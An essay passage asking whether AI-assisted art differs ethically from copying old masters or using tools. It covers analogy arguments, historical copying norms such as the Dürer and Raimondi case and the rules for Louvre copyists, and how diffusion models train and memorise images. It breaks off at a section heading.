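# Is the ethics of AI-assisted creative work different in kind from the ethics of copying past masters or using power tools?

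## What is being compared, and what would a difference in kind be?

Generative models are programs that produce new images, text or sound after a developer has fitted them to a very large number of existing works. Image generators such as DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached a wide public in 2022, and people began arguing almost at once about whether it is wrong to build or use them. Artists object that companies took their work without asking or paying, and that typing a description is not making a picture. Defenders usually compare generators to older practices and tools that hardly anyone condemns. They say that artists have always learned by copying, and that a generator is only a tool, like a camera or a power saw.

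People often give the two replies together, but the replies defend different people. The remark about copying defends the developer, the company or research group that trains a model on other people's art. It rests on the apprenticeship analogy, the claim that training a model on existing art is morally like a student learning by studying and copying it. *When Is Fair Use “Fair” for AI (and When Is It “Use”)?* (Boyd, 2024), an essay on the American copyright rule that allows some copying without permission, quotes a typical version from Udio, a company that makes a music generator. Udio says its model learned from recordings just as "students listen to music and study scores". The remark about tools defends the user, who makes pictures with the finished model. It rests on the tool analogy, the claim that using a generative model is morally like using any other instrument. An essayist for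 the Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics centre at DePauw University in Indiana, calls generative AI a tool "just like a camera, a paintbrush, or a chisel".

One well-known picture involves both the user and the developers. In August 2022 Jason Allen won a fine arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he had largely generated in Midjourney and then touched up. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze 2024) recounts that the public first asked whether Allen had cheated, and that the artists' protest movement that followed mainly accused the developers of theft. Because Allen didn't train the model and the developers didn't enter the competition, someone could blame either without blaming the other.

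The verdict on the developer may still affect the verdict on the user. If training turned out to wrong artists, users would be benefiting from that wrong, perhaps innocently, like someone who buys stolen goods in good faith. Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, notes that some legal systems let such a buyer keep the goods, while others, including the common law, do not. So even a firm conclusion about the developer would not settle the question about the user.

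Whether the pictures count as art is a separate question from whether making them wrongs anyone. Goetze distrusts attempts to settle the dispute by denying that they are art, partly because nineteenth-century critics said nearly the same of photographs.

### What the systems do

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting a set of examples, called the training data. For image generators, the examples are pictures with written descriptions, which developers usually gather with programs that crawl the web. One widely used collection, LAION-5B, holds more than 5 billion such pairs. A prompt is the instruction that a user gives the finished model, in words or as a picture. Goetze explains that the most popular type of image generator turns the prompt into a mathematical representation of the wanted image, starts from random noise, and gradually removes the noise,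 as if restoring a badly damaged copy of that image.

Style is harder to define. *The Art That Poses Back* (2026) treats it as an artist's recognisable visual signature, which may lie in recurring themes or in composition. For the study, ChatGPT produced pastiches of works supplied by twelve contemporary artists. Five computer-vision models measured how close each pastiche came to its original, and the artists also judged the results. Style matters to the dispute because an imitator can adopt a style without copying any single picture. Soon after Stable Diffusion was released, users found that adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt produced high-quality fantasy scenes. Stability AI, the model's developer, disabled the function for his work only after he objected in public.

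In 2022 a user mostly typed a sentence and took what came back. The systems of late 2026 allow much more. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes a September release that accepts sketches and reference photographs and follows editing instructions more reliably over several rounds. The company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) describes a November release that also animates pictures and keeps characters and products consistent between edits. On its fastest setting for software developers, it can produce an image in as little as six seconds. OpenAI counted more than 3 billion images a week in September and 4 billion in November. Ideogram, a competitor, advertises edits that leave the rest of the picture untouched, and offers custom models.

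How much the user contributes to the result varies enormously. The programmer Simon Willison gave the September system a line chart and the instruction "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully" (Willison 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). He got back the chart with a cartoon raccoon in front of it, chin in hand, in glasses and a white lab coat. On its desk were a mug with OpenAI's logo and three books with legible titles. He had asked for none of those details. Another user might draw a sketch, supply photographs and spend a day on corrections. The tool analogy may suit the second user far better than the first. Critics liken users like the first to a client ordering a picture from an artist (the commission analogy).

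### How an argument from analogy works

Both defences have the same logical shape. Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the standard form:

1. Two cases, *S* and *T*, share certain features that nobody disputes.
2. Beyond these, *S* has a feature *Q*.
3. So *T* plausibly has *Q* too, or something close to it.

In a moral argument by analogy, *S* is a practice that people already judge, such as a student copying in a museum, *T* is the disputed practice, and *Q* is the verdict. The premises support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. The arguer is in effect claiming that two cases which share features should share a verdict unless someone finds a relevant difference.

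Boyd sets out the developer's version of the argument as a series of premises. People may read, watch and listen to as much as they like, draw on it when they create, and profit from the result. How much they take in, and how fast, has no moral significance. An AI program also takes in existing works and uses them to create, and differs from a person only in quantity and speed. Therefore the companies do nothing impermissible. Boyd objects that "listening" and "studying" are things that beings with moral status do, and that the argument applies these words to software without justification. The premise about quantity and speed is at least as open to objection, because it assumes that doing the same thing on a vastly larger scale could not change the moral verdict.

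The user's defence depends on a different view of the machine. The Prindle essayist calls generative AI a tool because its algorithms are statistical models without consciousness, which do nothing until a person supplies input. In the apprenticeship analogy, the model (or the developer, through the model) resembles a student. Both comparisons could hold, since something could resemble a learner while its makers train it and a tool while its users work with it. But anyone who relies on both needs to explain in what respects each holds, and cannot treat the model as like a mind in one argument and unlike a mind in the next.

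An analogy succeeds only if its similarities bear on the conclusion, however many there are. Bartha reports an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, have exactly the same logical properties, yet nobody should infer from the way swans flock that congruent lines come in groups. Which similarities matter depends on the issue. Lamond observes that a knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. An AI developer and an art student are likewise much alike if the issue is who may look at a picture on public display, but the likeness is far less obvious if the issue is who ends up selling what to whom.

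An argument by analogy is also stronger when the two cases share a more specific description. Lamond treats tattooing and decorative branding as a close analogy and boxing and sadomasochism as a remote one, although both pairs involve harm to a consenting person. "Copying" is a very general description that covers what a pupil redrawing a Raphael, a forger, and an office photocopier all do.

Much of the persuasion comes from the choice of comparison. Goetze asks whether Allen was more like a swimmer in a low-drag suit or a marathon runner who takes a bus to the finish. Both comparisons involve a technical aid in a contest, but they suggest opposite verdicts.

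Lamond says a person faced with an analogy in ordinary moral argument has three main responses. They can accept that the same reasoning covers both cases, distinguish the cases, or accept that they match and conclude that the original judgement was mistaken. In this dispute, the third response would mean that human artists have also been wronging one another all along. Goetze takes that possibility seriously and states it as a dilemma: since all creative work draws on earlier work, either most art is theft or none is, including AI art. He escapes the dilemma by distinguishing the cases. But even a successful distinction only removes one argument for AI art, which might still be permissible on other grounds.

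### Kind, degree and threshold

Two practices differ morally in kind when some moral consideration applies to one and not at all to the other. They differ in degree when the same considerations apply to both with different weight. Copying a friend's lecture notes in secret differs in kind from copying them with permission, because only the secret copying involves the wrong of going behind the friend's back. Keeping borrowed notes for a week instead of an evening is a difference of degree, because it causes the friend more of the same inconvenience.

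The physical differences between a computer and a brain do not by themselves make the ethics different in kind. Some writers argue that generative AI cannot be creative because it has no body or because it works deterministically. Goetze sets these arguments aside as metaphysical rather than ethical. They would matter here only if somebody showed that a moral consideration depended on something like having a body or being undetermined.

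Debates over "kind or degree" tend to miss a third possibility, that a difference of degree can be large enough to reverse the verdict without any new consideration. Suppose a woman sits at her window and watches the street. Passers-by have a slight interest in not being observed, but few people would say she should draw the curtains. If a camera instead recorded everyone who walked past, every day, and kept the recordings, the same interest would be at stake, but many people who would defend the woman would want the camera taken down.

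A sum makes the structure plain. Give each consideration that bears on a practice a number, positive if it counts in favour and negative if it counts against, and add them up:

V = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The practice is permissible if V is not below zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the view is worth 10 to the woman and that each person observed loses 0.1. She notices thirty people, so V = 10 − 3 = 7. The camera is worth more to its owner, perhaps 50, but it records two thousand people, so V = 50 − 200 = −150. The verdict changes even though the considerations are the same. With a difference in kind, some term is zero for one practice and not for the other. That term may be small, so a difference in kind need not change the verdict. Whether a practice is different in kind and whether it is wrong are therefore separate questions.

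Not everyone will accept adding up considerations in this way. Someone who thinks consent limits what anyone may do to others, whatever the benefits, will refuse to weigh it against other considerations, and for that person a single difference in kind can settle the matter. People can also disagree about what counts as the same consideration. The harm is common to the window and the camera if it is described as "being observed", but belongs to the camera alone if it is described as "having one's movements over a month open to search". Under the second description, the threshold case starts to look like a difference in kind.

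Comparing the two practices at the same size shows whether an objection is only about scale. Suppose a camera records thirty people and erases its footage at nightfall. If this seems no worse than a woman watching them from her window, the objection was about scale. If some objection remains, such as that the thirty people had no idea a machine was recording them, then something other than scale separates the cases. The equivalent for generative art is a hobbyist who trains a small model on thirty drawings by one living illustrator, without asking, and uses it a few times. Goetze claims that artists share work so that other people may learn from it, and never agreed to its mass collection for building models. That would apply at least in part to the hobbyist, but his claim about speed and scale, which he thinks may be the most significant difference of all, would not.

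### Where a relevant difference might lie

Consent and payment, which the protesters raise first, are the obvious candidates for a difference in kind on the developer's side. Scale and who does the learning are two others. Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke* describes how an apprentice painter learned to mix paint, stretch canvas and see paintings in the world, and built relationships with a master and with patrons. The same essay warns against nostalgia, because apprentices might spend years reproducing one teacher's methods and the system shut out most people. Still, an apprenticeship produced a person who could paint, whereas a training run produces a file that a company usually owns.

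On the user's side, the main candidate for a difference in kind is control, meaning how far the finished picture follows from the user's decisions. The raccoon's lab coat, for example, did not follow from them. Answerability involves both the developer and the user. A human forger answers for the forgery, but when a generated picture turns out to copy or defame somebody, the user can blame the developer and the developer can blame the user.

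Honesty about how a work was made depends on what the audience has reason to believe. In Goetze's example, a student in a digital art class submits a generated image for a painting assignment. Goetze judges this to be plagiarism because the student claims credit for work that somebody or something else did. If the assignment had been to write a good prompt and retouch the result by hand, the student could have used the same generator without deceiving anyone.

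## What were the rules when artists copied the masters?

European artists learned by copying for centuries, as defenders of AI developers often point out, but the copying had rules. These depended on where an artist worked and what became of the copy. Some were laws, some were contract terms, and many were only customs, though breaking them hurt a painter's reputation.

### Workshops and guilds

The fullest early advice on copying is in a manual that the Tuscan painter Cennino Cennini wrote around 1400. In *The Craftsman's Handbook*, Daniel Thompson's 1933 translation, the beginner practises drawing on a small panel and then constantly copies the best works by great masters. Cennini tells him to choose the master with the greatest reputation and stay with him, because a pupil who follows one painter today and another tomorrow will get neither right. A pupil who keeps copying one painter will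 grasp that painter's style and, if he has any imagination, eventually develop his own. The next chapter ranks drawing from nature above every other model. In another translation, *Cennino Cennino's treatise on painting, part the first*, Cennini says he spent twelve years under a single teacher, Agnolo Gaddi.

Cennini also recommends tracing. The learner lays transparent paper over a head or figure by a great master, fixes the corners with wax and inks in the outlines that show through. Cennini doesn't suggest in these chapters that the learner ask the master first, or treat living masters differently from dead ones. This is one painter's advice, and we don't know how many workshops followed it. According to Italian Renaissance Learning Resources' *Excerpts from Cennino Cennini's Handbook*, only three manuscript copies survive, and the text was forgotten for a long time before the early nineteenth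 century.

Guilds were associations that controlled who could practise a trade in a town, and many painters' guilds were named after St Luke. The artist Eryk Salvaggio describes the system in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests. An apprentice paid to study with a master, who paid him as an assistant once he was useful. To join the guild, he made a masterpiece, a test piece to prove that he had learned the trade. Until he joined, he could not sell pictures under his own name, and his work was sold under the master's name if the master approved it. Salvaggio, who says he is not an art historian, makes the system sound too uniform. Rules varied from town to town, and painters in Florence, for instance, generally joined by paying a fee, without submitting a masterpiece.

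Sometimes the master paid the pupil. Giorgio Vasari, the sixteenth-century painter and biographer, copied out the agreement under which Michelangelo, aged thirteen, joined the workshop of Domenico and David Ghirlandaio on 1 April 1488. In the text hosted by SUNY Oneonta, the boy promises to obey the brothers for three years, and they promise to pay him 24 florins, with 6 in the first year, 8 in the second and 10 in the third. thecultural.me's *The Renaissance Bottega and Intergenerational Skill Transfer* compares this with the 38 florins a year that a skilled labourer earned, and claims that the Florentine guild obliged masters to give apprentices a contract and a salary. It is a weak source for a general rule, but Michelangelo's agreement is good evidence that a master might pay a gifted boy from the start.

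Whether selling a pupil's work under the master's name deceived buyers depended on what they took the name to mean. According to the art historian Grischka Petri, in *Der Fall Dürer vs. Raimondi. Vasaris Erfindung*, the monogram on a print around 1500 identified the product of a workshop, much as a trademark does. The Nuremberg artist Albrecht Dürer, for example, put his monogram, "AD", on some prints of saints that Hans Baldung had designed, and sold them himself. A client who wanted the master alone to do the work had to negotiate for that. Dürer promised Jakob Heller, who had ordered a painting, that nobody else would paint a stroke of it.

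In sixth-century China, the critic Xie He included transmission by copying among his six principles of painting. Later Chinese painters distinguished between tracing a work, copying it freehand, and painting a new picture in the manner of an old master, whom they often named in an inscription. Educated painters worked after the old masters throughout their lives, even once they were accomplished artists. So "how artists have always learned" covers several practices, of which the European workshop is only one.

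### Academies and museums

As academies took over the teaching of art from the guilds, copying became part of the curriculum. Sir Joshua Reynolds, the first president of the Royal Academy in London, lectured its students on imitation in 1774. In that lecture, the sixth in his *Seven Discourses on Art*, he argues that people learn to invent by getting to know other people's inventions, and that a painter who relies on his own mind alone soon starts repeating himself. Unlike Cennini, he wants the student to draw on many masters, because the peculiarities of any one of them are usually faults. He is also suspicious of copying whole pictures, and warns in his second lecture that it lets a student feel industrious without choosing or thinking.

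Reynolds treats the works of the ancients as a common store from which anyone may take ideas. He thinks the works of modern artists belong more to their authors. Still, he hardly considers a painter a plagiarist for taking an idea from a modern artist of an earlier generation, if the painter absorbs it completely into his own picture. He doesn't extend this licence to borrowing from a contemporary.

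When the Louvre opened as a museum in 1793, any artist could walk in and copy a masterpiece at an easel the museum lent for free. According to The Connexion's *France's long history of copying Old Masters at the Louvre*, so many came by the 1860s that officials asked for a letter of recommendation from a master or an art school. Copyists also had to register the painting they wanted, and the most popular works had time limits and waiting lists. Some copyists were students, among them Cézanne, who registered to copy a Poussin in 1863. Others copied for a living. The French state ordered copies of famous paintings for its offices and palaces, and churches needed to replace pictures they had lost in the Revolution.

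Artists still copy at the Louvre. Under the museum's 2026 visitor regulations, anyone who wants to copy a work must apply in advance to its Office of Copyists and respect any reproduction rights in the work. Visitors may sketch without asking, but only freehand, in lead pencil, on sheets no larger than A3, and without blocking anybody's view. The Petit Palais, another Paris museum, also allows small sketches in dry materials and requires authorisation for anything more substantial, according to its *Copyists* page.

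Journalists who have written about the Louvre's copyists agree on the rules for size and signature, though these do not appear in the museum's visitor regulations. Berning Sawa (2025), in *Copy that*, reports that the museum stamps and numbers each canvas and requires the copy to be a fifth larger or smaller than the original, to prevent forgery. The Connexion adds that the copy must carry the copyist's own signature, not the master's, and My Modern Met's *How Skilled Copyists Leave the Louvre with a Masterpiece Every Year* also describes a ban on reproducing the original signature. The accounts disagree about numbers, with Berning Sawa giving 90 three-month permits a year and The Connexion giving 250 copyists. Most of the painters whose pictures hang in the Louvre died long ago, so these precautions mainly protect whoever might buy the copy later.

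### Dürer's monogram

Prints gave copyists a larger market than paintings did, because one plate could supply hundreds of buyers in distant cities. The best-known dispute over copied prints comes from the chapter on the engraver Marcantonio Raimondi in the 1568 edition of Vasari's *Lives*. In the English text on Project Gutenberg, Raimondi arrives in Venice from Bologna, sees prints by Dürer on the Piazza San Marco and spends nearly all his money on them. He studies Dürer's manner stroke by stroke, then copies all thirty-six sheets of Dürer's woodcut *Passion* as copper engravings. He adds the initials "A.D.", and buyers take the copies for Dürer's work. Someone sends Dürer a set, and he travels to Venice in a rage to complain to the Signoria, the city's government. He obtains only an order that Raimondi stop using his name and signature, which leaves Raimondi free to copy the pictures.

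Petri argues that Vasari invented the lawsuit, and the evidence favors him. Raimondi included Dürer's monogram in his copies of the *Life of the Virgin*, not the *Passion*. He engraved seventeen sheets between about 1506 and 1508 for two Venetian publishers, the Sandri brothers. Dürer was already in Venice in 1506, so he cannot have gone there because of these copies. To sue, he would have needed a Venetian privilege, a temporary monopoly that the city granted mainly to people who printed there, and he never applied for one. The archives contain no record of a case. Petri concedes that several scholars still think the story may be essentially true.

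An order from Nuremberg closely matches the one in Vasari's story. On 3 January 1512 the town council ordered a stranger to remove fraudulent copies of Dürer's mark from some of the prints he was selling below the town hall. If he refused, the council would confiscate the prints as fakes. Petri suspects that Vasari had heard of this order and moved it to Venice. The order didn't forbid copying Dürer's work, and it isn't clear that the prints showed Dürer's designs.

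Copying the images themselves was usually legal unless a privilege protected the work. In 1502 Hieronymus Greff published a copy of Dürer's *Apocalypse* in Strasbourg with his own monogram in place of Dürer's, and no authority punished him. Emperor Maximilian granted a privilege for the books Dürer published in 1511, and at the end of them Dürer warned others not to steal another man's labour and invention. Anyone who reprinted the pictures, or sold reprints within the Empire, risked losing his property. The privilege had no force in Venice.

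Raimondi may not have meant to deceive anybody, even by copying Dürer's monogram. His last sheet carries his own mark and those of the publishers, who mainly sold holy pictures to devout customers with little interest in who had designed them. Petri follows the art historian Lisa Pon in reading the copied "AD" as an acknowledgement of the model. Raimondi could study an artist he admired and make some money at the same time. But Dürer resented being copied, and in a letter from Venice in February 1506 he complained that his enemies there copied his work in churches and wherever else they could find it.

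Raphael came to an arrangement with the same engraver. Vasari says that Raphael liked Raimondi's engraving of one of his drawings so much that he commissioned many more, and put an assistant, Baviera, in charge of the printing. The plates carried "R.S." for Raphael and "M.F." for Raimondi, and the sales brought Raphael a very large profit. Raimondi was probably no less skilful a copyist than before, but this time the designer had agreed, was credited on the plate, and shared in the proceeds.

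### "After" and tracing

Artists today use the word "after" to label an honest copy. A study "after Goya" takes its composition from Goya, and the copyist signs it. For an exhibition in 2025–26, the Centre Pompidou-Metz invited a hundred artists to copy something in the Louvre, and Jean-Philippe Delhomme called his painting *After Goya* followed by the title of the original portrait. The cover of the press kit for Centre Pompidou-Metz's *Copyists* (2025) shows a work by the design studio M/M. Its caption names the source in the same way and attributes the original to David's studio, not David himself. Illustrators who post studies online commonly follow this custom or just name the artist they copied.

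Fan artists have stricter customs about copying one another's work. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed fifteen queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024, about half of whom took part in fan communities. One fan artist described a taboo on "tracing", meaning directly copying another fan artist's drawing without credit or consent. The taboo doesn't cover a "base", a template that somebody publishes for others to draw over. Both involve drawing over someone else's lines, but the person who publishes a base has agreed to that use. The interviewee made the same distinction between generative models trained with and without artists' consent.

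The evidence for how widely fan artists hold this norm is thin, since it comes from one person's description and the study's fifteen volunteers were generally hostile to generative AI. Still, the rule is familiar in such communities, and it is close to the opposite of Cennini's advice. The difference in setting may explain part of the contrast. Cennini's reader traced a famous picture to train his hand and put the drawing in his folder. A fan artist who traces usually posts the result, perhaps to the same few thousand people who follow the artist she traced. Most of the artists in the study did not make a living from art, so recognition may be the main thing they stand to lose. Oddly, fan art borrows characters that belong to a studio or an author, often without a licence, yet the same community condemns borrowing a fellow fan's drawing.

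### What made copying acceptable

Across these cases, people tended to approve of copying when the copyist had legitimate access to the work, did the work of copying as a way to learn, did not pass the copy off as an original, and took from dead artists. Each condition has exceptions. An exception that people at the time tolerated, rather than condemned, shows that the condition was not really required.

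Artists needed legitimate access to the works they copied, but they seldom paid for the right to copy them. Cennini tells his pupils how to draw in churches and chapels. Michelangelo spent months copying Masaccio's paintings in the Carmine church in Florence, according to Lancaster University's *study by Michelangelo of the great works of the past*. Raimondi bought Dürer's prints, but not a licence to reproduce them. Defenders of AI developers therefore have a point when they say that students never paid the artists they studied. But the Louvre, which lets everyone sketch in pencil, requires painters to apply for permission. Permission becomes necessary at about the point where a copy could be hung on a wall and mistaken for the original.

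Cennini and Reynolds both justified copying because it trained the copyist's hand and judgement. But plenty of respectable copying taught nobody anything. The professionals who copied at the Louvre already knew how to paint. According to Vasari, the sixteenth-century engraver Raimondi made small figures of apostles and saints so that poor painters who were weak at drawing could use them. People accepted these uses because clients had ordered the Louvre copies and knew what they were getting, and Raimondi had made his saints for others to use. So copying could be acceptable even if the copyist learned nothing, but anyone who defends it as the way artists learn has to show that somebody learned something.

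The ban on passing off is the most consistent of the four rules. The Nuremberg council enforced it, the Louvre enforces it with stamps and signatures, and the fan artists' rule against uncredited tracing is a version of it. People often broke it. Vasari believed that others had made some of the *Passion* woodcuts after Dürer's death and sold them under his signature. The Albertina in Vienna has a Raimondi engraving on which somebody has added Dürer's monogram in ink. But contemporaries treated forgery as wrong, and nobody defended it as normal practice. The workshop's use of the master's name fits the rule as long as buyers understood the name as a workshop's brand.

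Many of the masters were dead partly because museums fill up with old pictures and the great reputations that Cennini recommends take time to build. Apprentices copied their living teachers all the time. Yet the complaints come mostly from the living, or from people who depended on the dead. Dürer complained himself, and after he died in 1528 his widow got the Nuremberg council to act against reprints of his writings and, in 1532, against a copy of one of his large woodcuts. They had reason to object because a copy of a Dürer could take a sale from him or his heirs, whereas Cézanne took no commissions away from Poussin, who had been dead for two centuries. The hobbyist who trains a small model on thirty drawings by a living illustrator is in this respect closer to Raimondi in Venice than to Cézanne in the Louvre.

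### Salvaggio's objection

Salvaggio uses this history against the apprenticeship analogy. He thinks that people who invoke it consider only one part of apprenticeship, looking at pictures and reproducing them. Apprentices also drew from nature, had a teacher who corrected them, and worked towards a picture of their own that would admit them to the guild. In his view, the idea that artists had free access to great art is also recent. Most of it hung in churches or private collections, travel was expensive, and somebody had generally paid for whatever a student saw. He says that if anyone is an apprentice, it is the artist whose work a company has taken, because she now labours for a master without her name on the product.

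Some of Salvaggio's history needs correcting. Michelangelo's agreement shows that apprentices did not always pay. Access was also easier than he allows, since people could draw in churches, and prints carried designs across Europe. Vasari credits engravers with letting every country see the work of the best masters, and in Verheyen's reading he mentioned particular prints so that readers could learn an artist's style from them. Salvaggio names Andy Warhol as the most popular advocate of free access to the masters, but the Louvre was lending easels more than 160 years before Warhol painted soup cans. He dates the first European museum to 1734, but the Ashmolean in Oxford opened in 1683. He also imagines a guild rule against selling copies made in a museum. In Paris, at least, the revolutionaries had abolished the guilds two years before the Louvre opened, and its copyists easily found buyers.

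He also describes a more recent case too broadly, writing that in 2023 the courts found Warhol's work derivative and required his estate to pay the photographers he had used. The Supreme Court's decision that year concerned one photographer, Lynn Goldsmith, and the licensing of one image to a magazine. The court expressed no view on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the picture.

Salvaggio's main complaint survives these corrections, but they show that it answers only part of the analogy. An apprentice's father and master agreed on terms, and one paid the other. The apprentice usually had no such agreement with the other artists whose work he copied. Michelangelo had a contract with Ghirlandaio but none with Masaccio, who had died sixty years earlier. Salvaggio's best evidence, the fees, feedback and path to mastery, concerns teachers, while defenders of AI developers are thinking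 of artists like Masaccio. An illustrator whose pictures end up in a training set never agreed to teach anybody, so guild fees are a poor argument that she should have been paid.

Salvaggio's reversal of the metaphor fits in one respect, since both the apprentice and the illustrator go uncredited when the work is sold. But the apprentice received training, often lodging, and the prospect of one day selling under his own name, which is why Ludovico Buonarroti apprenticed his son. The illustrator has received none of these from the developer, so her position is worse than the apprentice's.

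His more damaging point is that training a model, unlike an apprenticeship, teaches nobody to paint. For a company that collects pictures to build a product, the closest precedent in this history is probably Raimondi and the Sandri brothers rather than any student. They took the designs of a living artist, Dürer, reworked them in another medium and sold them to buyers who mostly did not care whose they were. Venetian law let them do it, but Dürer thought it was theft. Even this comparison is loose, because Raimondi reproduced particular sheets line by line, while an image generator mostly produces pictures that match no single work in its training data.

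## Does an image model learn from pictures as a student does?

Udio's comparison of its music model to students who study scores is a claim about how the model learns. Researchers have published enough about training to test such claims, at least for diffusion models, the type of image generator that starts from noise and gradually removes it. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gave the method a simple and widely used form. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) adapted it into the design behind Stable Diffusion. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, also disclosed what they trained it on and for how long, which companies seldom do for the generators they sell today.

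### One step of training

The part of Stable Diffusion that makes pictures is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with about 890 million adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. In each step of training, a program does the following:

1. It takes a picture and its caption from the training data. An encoder compresses the picture, so that 512 by 512 pixels become a grid of 64 by 64 points with four numbers at each.
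2. It picks a noise level between 1 and 1,000 at random and mixes that much random noise into the grid. Level 1 barely changes the picture, and level 1,000 leaves almost nothing but noise.
3. It feeds the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption to the network, which returns an estimate of the noise.
4. It compares the estimate with the noise it actually added.
5. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

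Then it starts again with other pictures. According to Rombach's *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card*, the developers processed 2,048 pictures in each step. The training history on the *Stable Diffusion* page of Hugging Face, which hosts the model, adds up to about 1.2 million steps for version 1.4.

Engineers call the error that training reduces the loss. For a diffusion model with captions it is:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

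ε is the noise that the program added, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, where θ stands for all the network's weights. The network's three inputs are z_t, the compressed picture after the program has added noise at level t; the level t; and τ(y), the caption y after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. The double bars and the square mean that the program subtracts the estimate from the true noise at every point, squares the differences and adds them up. E is the average over all pictures, noise levels and random draws of noise.

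The noisy picture is a mixture, z_t = √a · z + √(1 − a) · ε, where z is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. Suppose one number in the grid is 0.5, a is 0.64, and the noise at that point is −1. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the network estimates the noise as −0.7, it is off by 0.3, and the squared error is 0.09. An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean picture. Subtracting 0.6 × (−0.7) from the mixture and dividing by 0.8 gives (−0.2 + 0.42) ÷ 0.8 = 0.275, whereas the true noise would give exactly 0.5. So weights that predict noise well must capture a good deal about what pictures look like.

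The loss doesn't measure a picture's quality or who made it. An artist's name enters training only through captions. When captions include a name, the model can lower its loss by linking that name to what the pictures have in common. This is presumably how users could ask for fantasy scenes in Greg Rutkowski's style.

### From noise to a picture

To make a picture, the program fills a grid with random noise and gives the network the prompt in place of a caption. The network estimates the noise. The program subtracts a small part of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner grid back to the network at a lower noise level. Ho and colleagues also add a little fresh noise in each cycle and run 1,000 cycles. The developers of Stable Diffusion used 50 cycles when they evaluated it. A decoder then expands the finished grid into pixels.

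The prompt affects every round. For each point in the grid, the network scores every word in the prompt and draws most on those with the highest scores. If the prompt mentions a raccoon and a chart, "raccoon" may dominate in one corner and "chart" in another. Stable Diffusion can also strengthen the prompt's influence. In the later phases of training, the developers left out 10 per cent of the captions so that the network could estimate noise without one. When a user asks for a picture, the program makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them.

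Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The weights stay the same throughout, however many pictures people make.

### Why the pictures are new

A network that reduced this loss as far as possible would never make a new picture, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. For any noisy grid, the best estimate is an average of the training pictures, each weighted by how likely it is to be the one under the noise. As the noise comes off, the grid drifts towards one training picture, which increases that picture's weight and pulls the grid closer to it in the next round. Whatever the starting noise, the process ends in a copy of a training picture.

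Real networks make new pictures because they fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli studied simple networks that process a picture only through small sliding windows, and traced the shortfall to two limits. The network adjusts each point using only the neighbourhood around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Distant parts of a picture can therefore come to resemble different training pictures. The result is a mosaic in which each patch fits its neighbours but the whole matches no single original.

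Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. An ideal network could produce only those two. A network limited to three-by-three-pixel windows produces an enormous number of blotchy patterns, in which the centre pixel of every window has the same colour as most of that window.

They also calculated, without training anything, what picture a network with these limits should produce from a given patch of noise. They took only the window size at each noise level from trained networks. Then they gave the same noise to trained networks and compared the results, using four collections of tiny pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and celebrities' faces. The median agreement was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last rounds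 the window is less than about five pixels wide, so the network can start a leg in one part of the picture without any information about how many legs there already are.

This is strong evidence about small networks, but it explains less about the generators people use. Those also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect one another. When Kamb and Ganguli tested a network with such layers, the agreement fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 they got by assuming that the network reproduced training pictures. The attention layers seemed to make a coherent object from the mosaic.

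The theory gives some support to critics who call generated pictures collages, as the plaintiffs do in a lawsuit mentioned in *AI Art is Theft*. Goetze thinks their argument is too broad, since it would also condemn people who make collages with scissors and glue. Salvaggio says in *Cybernetic Forests* that a model's formulas recreate the training data, and that new pictures appear because the company applies those formulas to random noise. According to the theory, random noise alone would not be enough, because an ideal network would turn any noise into a training picture. But he is right that the novelty comes from a kind of error.

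### Bytes per picture

Stable Diffusion is far too small to hold a copy of everything in its training data. At four bytes each, 890 million weights take up about 3.6 gigabytes, and people usually give the size of the early versions as about 4 gigabytes. The familiar argument divides this by 2.3 billion pictures, the figure Salvaggio uses and roughly the size of the English-language collection from which the developers drew:

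4,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,300,000,000 pictures ≈ 1.7 bytes per picture

One typed letter takes up a byte.

The estimate of 2.3 billion training pictures is almost certainly too high. By the model card's figures, the first phase of training covered at most about 485 million pictures (237,000 × 2,048), and the later phases used filtered selections. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at 160 million. That gives 25 bytes per picture, enough to write "a mountain lake at sunset", whereas a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 bytes before compression. The corrected number of bytes per picture is about fifteen times higher, but the conclusion about a typical picture is the same.

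But an average can hide exceptions. Suppose the weights devoted 50,000 bytes to each of a hundred pictures, enough for a decent copy. That would use 5 million bytes, about a thousandth of the model, and leave the average for the other pictures at 24.97 bytes instead of 25. The weights are not really divided this way, but the calculation shows they have room for a few near-perfect copies.

The pictures that an image model memorises tend to be those that occur many times in its training data. In the second phase of training, Stable Diffusion's developers ran 194,000 steps on a selection of 170 million pictures, using each picture a little more than twice on average. A picture with a hundred copies in the selection would have come up more than two hundred times. The developers say in a later version of the model card, hosted by Hugging Face, that they took no extra measures to remove duplicates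 and saw some memorisation of duplicated images.

### Pictures that come back

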